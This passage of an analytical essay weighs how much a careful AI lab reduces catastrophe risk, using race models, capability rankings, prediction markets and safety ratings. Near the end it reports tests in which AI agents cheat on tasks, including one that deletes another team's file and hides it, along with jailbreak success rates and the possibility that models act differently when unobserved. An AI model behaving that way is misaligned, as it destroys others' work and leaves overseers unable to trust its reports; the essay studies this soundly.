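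These rules also affect how hard people try. Hirshleifer showed that people contribute too little to public goods, but that the problem is much milder under a weakest-link rule and worse under a best-shot rule. Someone who knows that nobody can make up for a gap in the dyke has a good reason to fill it, while someone who expects a neighbour to win the prize has little reason to try. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory and found strong support for it. I doubt that this should reassure anyone about AI, because a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may not guard against it, just as a resident who doesn't believe in floods won't build a dyke.

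### How the loser affects the race

The calculations above keep A's risk at 15% and B's at 30% whatever k is. In practice, labs may change their behaviour when the loser's system matters too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this with a mathematical model of two rivals racing for a dangerous technology. The Centre for the Governance of AI published an early version of the paper.

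Each rival starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety. Devoting more to safety reduces its performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology, and the more it has devoted to safety, the less likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both sides equally.

The authors also use the word "decisiveness", but they mean something different from k. Their decisiveness, D here, measures how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins:

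chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−D × lead))

If D is 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance is 62% if D is 5 and 73% if D is 10. A race can be decisive in this sense even if the winner has no power to stop later systems. In the model, a higher D usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting a corner on safety then raises a developer's chance of winning by more.

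The "information hazard" in the early version's title is the risk that rivals become more reckless when they learn each other's capabilities. If they discover that they are close, both cut back sharply on safety, but they compete less if they discover that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes the race more dangerous than secrecy only when D is high, above about 6 in one set of simulations. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States built quickly because it thought it was far behind the Soviet Union. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

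In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. The authors then let the loser's count as well:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

The winner's share, γ (gamma), ranges from 1 when only the winner matters to 0.5 when both matter equally. It resembles k more than D does, though it describes a share of total safety, not the chance of preventing a later disaster. The early version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), relates γ to how AI might develop. If one lab suddenly discovers a powerful new algorithm and the others can copy a safe version of it, γ is close to 1. If progress is gradual, even the labs that are behind have powerful systems when the race ends, and γ is closer to an equal share.

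The race becomes more dangerous as its outcome depends more on the loser's system. One reason is that the loser has often cut more corners, since it was less capable and had to take risks to keep up. The other is that each side benefits less from its own care when part of the outcome depends on its rival, so it spends less on safety. In the version of the model where neither side knows its own capability, this second effect cuts each side's safety spending by 45% when the race changes from one in which only the winner's system matters to one in which both matter equally. This figure assumes that each side values its rival's safe success at a tenth of its own and was not already spending the maximum on safety.

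If AI labs behave in the same way, the bottom rows of the table are too optimistic, because A and B would both become less careful as k fell. But a low k may also make losing less frightening, and a lab that expects to survive coming second has less reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm. In their model, both sides spend more on safety when defeat matters less. A fall in k could therefore raise or lower the labs' own risks.

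## How can a lab's chance of being first be estimated?

The 25% in the example is invented, and nobody can estimate the real figure by counting past cases because, as far as outsiders can tell, no lab has reached dangerous capability yet. Forecasters have to use indirect evidence, most of which is about a slightly different race from the one in the calculation.

### First to what?

Being first is easiest to see when it means having the highest test score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests alone, but it scored 164 on the software engineering tests alone, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Newer models have since replaced both, but the pattern may have lasted.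 Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although it won their own test.

Strength in software probably matters more if being first means being first to automate AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses two milestones from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good as the best human researchers and can take over all of a lab's research. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can do nearly all white-collar work. A lab could pass the first milestone with a model it never releases, and the extra research might then let it reach every later milestone first.

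Dangerous capability could come before either milestone or after both. A model might help someone make a biological weapon before it can run a research lab, or be able to run a lab but not to take control of anything. No test shows when a system becomes able to cause a catastrophe. The test by Kan and colleagues comes closer than a general score because its eleven subjects include cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), but nobody knows what result on its 206 tasks would indicate that ability. High scores don't guarantee competence at ordinary work either. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

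A lab might also cross an important line without anyone being sure of it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

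### The record of who has led

The index offers the longest public record of the race. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, as Epoch AI reports. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of those changes, a lab replaced its own model. The website Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 changes from one lab to another since GPT-4.

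Because the lead changes so often, today's leader has only a small advantage in a race that may last for years. If dangerous capability is two years away and the lead keeps changing every seven weeks, about 15 more models will take first place before then. The record is more useful for identifying the contenders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all held the lead, and if the three were equally likely to hold it when dangerous capability arrives, each would have a one-in-three chance.

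A ranking also makes the order of the top models look more certain than it is. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The intervals overlap, so o3 may not have been better. Google's best model trailed by a similar margin in late October 2026.

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration shows up only when those are included. A lab that holds a model back for months, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, will look weaker than it is. This error is likely to be larger for careful labs, whose chances we are trying to estimate.

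### Shares of computing power

Labs need many chips to train models and test research ideas, so a lab's share of computing power might predict its chance of winning. The available figures are mostly for spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's.

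Both companies have also made large commitments to future computing power, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, puts at $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. If these two were the only competitors and their chances were proportional to these commitments, Anthropic would have a 41% chance of being first and OpenAI 59%. But they have other competitors, and chips that arrive in several years won't help a lab if the race ends sooner. Labs also use much of their computing power to serve customers, which adds little to research.

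Google's recent history shows that owning chips is only loosely connected to leading. In July, SemiAnalysis put OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead and Google in fifth place, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The analysts blamed an agreement that leased Anthropic up to a million of Google's AI chips and gave Google no right to take them back when its own researchers ran short. Google had also lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, to OpenAI. The analysts thought Meta might overtake Google within six months. By late October, however, Google's best model was only three index points behind the leaders. An estimate based on the July ranking would have put Google's chance much too low.

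### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. The market closest to the question here is on Manifold, a site that uses play money. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* had these odds in November 2025:

| First to reveal human-level AGI | Chance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Microsoft | 29% |
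| Google | 24% |
| Anthropic | 12% |
| xAI or another AI project led by Elon Musk | 10% |
| Another company | 10% |
| A government or group of governments | 9% |
| Meta | 6% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | 0.7% |

The odds are a year old, and Anthropic's models have done very well since. The market's rules also differ from the question in the calculation. The winner is whoever will "first publicly reveal human-level AGI", so a lab or government that kept its system secret could be first without winning. If nobody has succeeded by 2030, the market pays out according to "who has made the most progress towards the criteria", so traders who expect that outcome are betting on who will be furthest along by then.

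A market on the exchange Kalshi has even less to do with danger. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, it pays out if a company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence". The company must use those words or the abbreviation; phrases such as "AGI-level" don't count. Traders put the chance at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. The market would pay out on an exaggerated announcement, but not on a dangerous system that its maker kept quiet about. It also doesn't cover which company will be first.

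A broader Manifold question, *Will AGI come from a company*, gives some idea of the chance that an outsider wins. Traders put a 67% chance on AGI coming from a company whose main product is access to a model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which leaves about a third for everyone else. But the rules define AGI as a model that can solve any "Human-complete task", which is not a standard term.

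Problems with small print are common enough to have their own slang. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a "rulescuck" as someone who foresaw the event but lost the bet on a technicality. Markets on AI catastrophe have a further problem. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so traders who care only about outcomes in which they get paid should favour the safer lab. In the example, A wins safely in 21.25% of races and its rivals win safely in 52.5%, so A accounts for 28.8% of the races that anyone survives. A market could therefore show 29% for A when its real chance of being first is 25%. The error would be smaller if the market paid out well before the catastrophe.

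### Evidence from inside a lab

METR has seen more of how one lab works than most outsiders have. From August to October 2026, it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

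METR's tentative view was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. By that standard, Anthropic had not finished automating research.

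Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company has methods that its competitors lack, which is a reason to raise the estimate of its chance of being first. But companies tend to guard their secrets whether or not a competitor would learn much from them. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

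For estimating p, the bigger limitation is that METR examined one lab, Anthropic. A lab's chance of being first depends on its speed relative to other labs, and OpenAI and Google may have sped up just as much. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

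### How long are the leads?

A gap in index points is easier to interpret when converted to time. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Google's three-point deficit in late October equaled about two and a half months of progress, and GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equaled less than two months. If progress is now twice as fast, a rival could close either gap in half the time.

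Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* reports that in April 2026 China's Qwen3.5-Omni was within three or four points of GPT-5.4 Pro, which led the index with 158. That gap is about three months, and the article described it as effectively closed. Other evidence suggests a longer lead. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and general scores may overstate the ability of models that are tuned to the tests. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that on a separate index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top five models scored between 54 and 58 in October, while Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. The true lead is probably closer to six months than to three. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower development, and writes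 that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

AI-driven research could make these leads more important or wipe them out. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and each lab's progress doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. The leader then spends three months at double speed while its rival continues at the old speed. By the time the rival speeds up, the gap in ability has doubled to six months of progress at the old speed, but the rival still reaches each new level three months after the leader did.

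The rival can catch up faster if it doesn't have to make every discovery itself. It might hire the leader's staff, copy the leader's methods or steal its model, and so speed up before its own models are good enough to help. At double its old speed, it would make three months' progress in six weeks. A safe winner with a lead of only six weeks would have little time to protect the world from the next system, so its decisiveness would be low (see "What if later systems can also cause the catastrophe?"). A lab can therefore have a good chance of being first without much chance of settling the outcome.

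The effect may already be large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled and works back to how much faster the researchers must be working:

- Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power isn't growing any faster, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
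- Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If both matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of fast progress, the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers the last figure very uncertain. That figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. If better models keep making researchers faster, dangerous capability may arrive sooner, leaving less time for the labs' current rankings to change. Today's leaders would then have a better chance of being first than the record of constant turnover suggests.

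### From a lead to a probability

Economists use a *contest function* to turn an advantage into a chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply one to two countries that are deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in capability, a combination of factors such as computing power, research progress and national income. σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty, which is high when nobody knows what it would take to build superintelligence. The curve is the same one that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, with 1/σ in place of their D, so σ determines how much a given lead is worth:

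| Leader's advantage (Δ) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 62% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 92% | 73% |

More uncertainty moves the odds closer to even. An advantage of 0.3 makes the leader almost certain to win when σ is 0.1, but gives it only about a two-in-three chance when σ is 0.5. The lab with the most chips should win if everyone knows that whoever trains the largest model will win, but a smaller lab may get there first if winning depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

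Roussel and colleagues use σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 as illustrations, not measurements. Their formula also assumes that somebody wins. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible should raise the chance that nobody builds it, but in the formula it only brings the two sides' chances of winning closer together. The model also gives a boost to a country that races while the other pauses, so a lab that wants a higher p has a reason to take more risks (see "Does the safety advantage survive in the cases where the lab wins?").

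A standard extension of the formula works for any number of labs. Each lab gets a weight of e^(−months behind/σ), where σ is now in months, and its chance of being first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The next table uses the October index scores for the three American labs. For the best Chinese developer, it uses the six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity, for lack of a better measure.

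| Developer | Months behind | σ = 3 months | σ = 6 months | σ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 39% | 33% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 39% | 33% | 30% |
| Google | 2.6 | 17% | 22% | 24% |
| Best Chinese developer | 6.5 | 5% | 11% | 17% |

(Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) A σ of three months might suit a race that ends within a year, since today's order will probably still matter then. A σ of twelve months suits a longer race, which leaves time for more reversals like Google's. If σ were very large, the current rankings would be irrelevant and all four labs would have about a 25% chance.

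The same method can roughly estimate how much caution lowers a lab's chance of being first. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If only Anthropic waited, and it lost four weeks, its chance of being first would fall from 33% to 30% with a σ of six months, or from 39% to 32% with a σ of three months. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues estimate that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which would hardly change the odds.

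### An estimate for Anthropic

The table covers only four developers, so its figures for Anthropic are too high. Some of the probability should go to Meta, xAI, other Chinese companies, governments, and labs that are still small or don't exist yet. According to FutureSearch, the best models from Thinking Machines, a well-known newcomer, scored 25 and 26 in October on the index where the leaders scored between 54 and 58. To catch up, a newcomer would probably need a new method as well as money. A government has an easier route because it can take over a lab that is already ahead. If that happened to Anthropic, its system coming first would no longer count as a win for the careful lab.

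Mergers could also change a lab's chance of being first. If OpenAI and Google combined, Anthropic's chance would stay about the same unless the merged company moved faster than either had alone. If Anthropic merged with Google, the new company would have a 55% chance in the middle column. Whether that made the world safer would depend on whose safety practices the new company kept.

Setting aside 10% to 30% for everyone outside the table brings Anthropic's chance to between about 21% and 35%. The other methods suggest a wider range. Traders gave Anthropic only 12% in November 2025, and although those odds predate its recent rise, they deserve some weight. The computing commitments and METR's findings fit a higher figure, especially if Anthropic has sped up its research more than its competitors have. A range of 15% to 40% seems reasonable, with the most likely values between 25% and 30%.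 An estimate much above 40% would need to explain why OpenAI, Google and everyone else together have less than a 60% chance.

If Anthropic had Lab A's safety margin of 15 points, the range would change the result as follows:

| Chance of being first (p) | Risk removed if the first system decides everything (k = 1) | Risk removed by better practices if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.25 points | 6.4 points |
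| 25% | 3.75 points | 7.1 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 8.25 points |

The last column uses the earlier model with a single rival. When the first system decides everything (k = 1), the benefit at the highest estimate of p is more than two and a half times the benefit at the lowest. When k is 0.5, it is only about 30% larger, because much of the value of good practice no longer depends on winning. The safety margin can matter more than p or k, since none of the evidence on rankings, chips or research speed shows that any real lab is 15 points safer than its rivals. With a margin of 5 points, even a 40% chance of being first would remove only 2 points of risk at k = 1, less than A removes with a 15% chance and its full 15-point margin.

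## Does the safety advantage survive in the cases where the lab wins?

If the first system determines the outcome, a lab's safety advantage matters only in the races it wins. That advantage may be smaller than usual in those races, because a lab can improve its chance of being first by testing less and releasing sooner.

Suppose A is careful half the time. It then has a 10% chance of being first and its full margin of 15 points. The other half of the time A hurries, which raises its chance to 40% but cuts its margin to 3 points. On average, A has a 25% chance and a margin of 9 points, and multiplying the averages gives a benefit of 2.25 points. That figure is too high:

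- when A is careful, it removes 10% × 15 = 1.5 points
- when A hurries, it removes 40% × 3 = 1.2 points
- on average, it removes 1.35 points

In 400 races, A wins 20 of the 200 in which it is careful and 80 of the 200 in which it hurries. Because four-fifths of its wins are hurried, its average margin when it wins is only 5.4 points. It wins a quarter of all races, so this margin is worth an average of 1.35 points per race. Someone who knew A's win rate but had inspected A only when it was careful would estimate 3.75 points, nearly three times the true figure.

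Hurrying makes A four times as likely to win but lowers its benefit from 1.5 points to 1.2. Hurrying would raise the benefit only if A's margin stayed above 3.75 points.

The effect can also go the other way, because a lab that is far ahead is likely to win and has time to be careful. If A had the 15-point margin when its chance was 40%, and the 3-point margin when its chance was 10%, it would remove 3.15 points, more than the estimate based on averages. The value of A's safety advantage therefore depends heavily on whether labs win through skill or by taking risks.

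### How rivalry makes the winner less safe

An early model of this trade-off comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
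4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's AI matters.
5. A team values its own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and A is 0.3 ahead of B. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth at most s − 0.3 to B, since that is the chance that B's AI turns out safe. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. B gains by overtaking whenever e × s is more than 0.3, so A has to cut its own safety until that is no longer true:

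winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Lowering the enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises A's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 40%. Complete safety makes sense for A only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The formula doesn't include how careful the winner wants to be. If B won with the same lead, its AI would be as dangerous as A's, so A has no safety advantage. This is partly an assumption, since the model gives every team the same enmity. But in the derivation, the winner's risk depends on the runner-up's enmity, so if the teams differ, the one with less enmity is the more dangerous winner at any given lead. Suppose A wouldn't much mind a safe victory by B and has an enmity of 0.5, while B has an enmity of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of catastrophe is 70% if A wins and 40% if B wins.

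Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The next table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2, meaning that the range of possible capabilities is twice as wide as the handicap from going from no precautions to complete safety.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
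|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Each entry is the chance of a catastrophe. AI companies compare their models on public tests, which puts them closer to the bottom row than the top. More teams and more enmity both raise the chance of catastrophe here. So does a smaller μ, because a team can then gain more from taking risks than from being capable. When capability hardly matters, all the teams abandon precautions.

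In this model, though, when teams know only their own capability, the most capable team chooses the most safety and still wins. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety of 0.8 and beats a team with a capability of 1 that chooses 0.5. Rivalry still lowers every team's safety. But for labs to win *because* they cut corners, as A does in the example, they have to differ in something besides capability, such as how much they want to win.

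### When everyone ends up equally careful

In 1942, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, learned that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race. He later settled on about three chances in a million as the highest acceptable risk. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls the precision of that estimate "pure fantasy" and uses the episode to introduce a model of how rivals choose their restrictions.

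Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and the player more likely to win. If any player loosens its restrictions past a limit that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

A player that is stricter than its loosest rival will loosen its restrictions to match, because this makes it more likely to win and adds nothing to the risk, which the rival has already set. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (an outcome in which each player makes one definite choice and none would gain by changing its choice alone), all the players therefore have the same restrictions. The safety margin is then zero, even between players who feel very differently about the risk. The player that most wants to win determines how strict the restrictions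 can be.

The risk can be high even if nobody cares very much about winning. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth as much as the catastrophe is bad, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. How much the players loosen them depends on how strongly the contest rewards a small advantage:

| Chance of winning for a player 10% looser than its only rival | Best stable outcome with 2 players | With 5 players |
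|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% risk | 4.5% risk |
| 95% | 42% risk | 32% risk |

In this model, two players are the worst case. With more rivals, loosening the restrictions a little is less likely to win the race, so each player is less tempted to do it. Armstrong and colleagues usually found the reverse, which is a good reason not to draw firm conclusions from either model about the ideal number of labs.

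Polborn's result depends on the loosest player setting the risk for everyone, the weakest-link case described earlier. If only the first system mattered, A's strictness would reduce the risk in every race A won, and A would have a reason to stay strict. The result also requires that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it costs money, a player with much less desire to win may stay stricter than the others. A could keep its margin this way, but the margin wouldn't make anyone safer, because the loosest player would still set the risk.

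### Why fear of catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a great danger won't make everyone cautious if the loser suffers as much as the winner. In the model, two players each decide whether to deploy an AI now or let the other go first. V is the value of a safe AI, I is the cost of deploying it, D is the harm that a catastrophe does to each player, π is the chance that the AI is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize.

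payoff from going first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

payoff from going second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected harm, (1 − π) × D, is the same on both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the loser gets nothing, deployment reduces a player's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 100. A player does better by going first if V is above 14.3, but the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if V is above 57.1. Between those values is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though each expects a net loss. Raising the harm from a catastrophe to 1,000 widens this region, because the players still start to rush at 14.3 but the expected payoff isn't positive until V reaches 443.

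A lab that believes its AI is safer than its rival's has a stronger incentive to deploy first. Suppose A thinks that its AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, as in the running example. The expected harms no longer cancel out. By going first, A reduces the expected harm by 15% × 100, or 15, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. A would therefore deploy first even if its AI had no commercial value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

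The margin that makes A's victory worth having is thus also A's reason to hurry, and hurrying can use the margin up. In the model, the chance of a safe AI depends on the time, τ (tau), spent on safety research and on λ (lambda), the speed at which that research succeeds:

chance that the AI is safe = 1 − e^(−λτ)

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) If A needs twelve months of research to get its risk down to 15%, the risk is still 30% after about seven and a half months. If A deployed then, four and a half months early, it would be as dangerous as the rival it wanted to beat.

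The harm cancels out because the model assumes that if A waits, its rival deploys with the same risk. If A's restraint gave its rival a reason to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race starts and can reach stable cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The other important assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the loser 43% of the prize would be enough to stop both players from deploying before it was in their joint interest.

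### What outsiders can measure

These models show how a margin could disappear, but they contain no data about real companies. The broadest outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to early June. One of the seven, Robert Trager, co-wrote the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The overall score uses the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

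| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F |

Anthropic came first overall, as it had in the previous edition, and led in five of the six areas. How much this lead matters if Anthropic builds the decisive system depends on which company would otherwise have built it. Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI and 2.01 higher than xAI. Existential safety, the area most relevant to this question, covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ in this area, and every company outside the top three failed.

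Nobody knows how to convert a grade into a safety margin, and the margin could be small even for a company with excellent practices. Information sharing also makes up a sixth of the overall score. Publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering the institute's survey improves a company's grade, but may be weak evidence of whether its next system is safe.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges other gaps. It relies mainly on public information, has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and cannot assess how much a company spends protecting its models from theft. It also says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is probably what matters most when a lab is under pressure. The institute also has views of its own. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and one of its indicators is whether a company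 has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled.

Tests of the models depend less on what companies choose to disclose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful abilities, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test puts each model through 25 such scenarios and repeats each version five times.

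| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. On this measure, Google's models are clearly worse than OpenAI's. The results don't show that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate. Within Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so the risk from a Google win could differ greatly depending on which model became the decisive system.

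Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards hold up against people seeking help with weapons. An attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for chemical weapons were 1.4% and 5.7%. The companies do differ in how well they protect their products against misuse, but these figures don't show what a model would do if it could escape human control. A model that rarely cheats when it has little to gain might behave differently when it has a lot to gain, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

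Both sources offer some evidence against the idea that labs get ahead by neglecting safety. The three companies with the most capable models also have the three highest safety scores, and the two at the top of the capability rankings have the agents that cheat least. Precautions may slow development less than they do in the race models, particularly where customers want reliable agents. Another explanation is that the richest companies can afford to spend more on both capability and safety. Comparing companies also can't show what happens when one of them starts to hurry. That would require measuring the same lab before and during the last months of a close race, on systems it might not have released.

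### The end of the unilateral pause

When a careful lab is under pressure, promises are one way for it to keep its safety margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. It used to include a commitment to pause if the safeguards fell behind, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, with version 3 of the policy.

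The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement.

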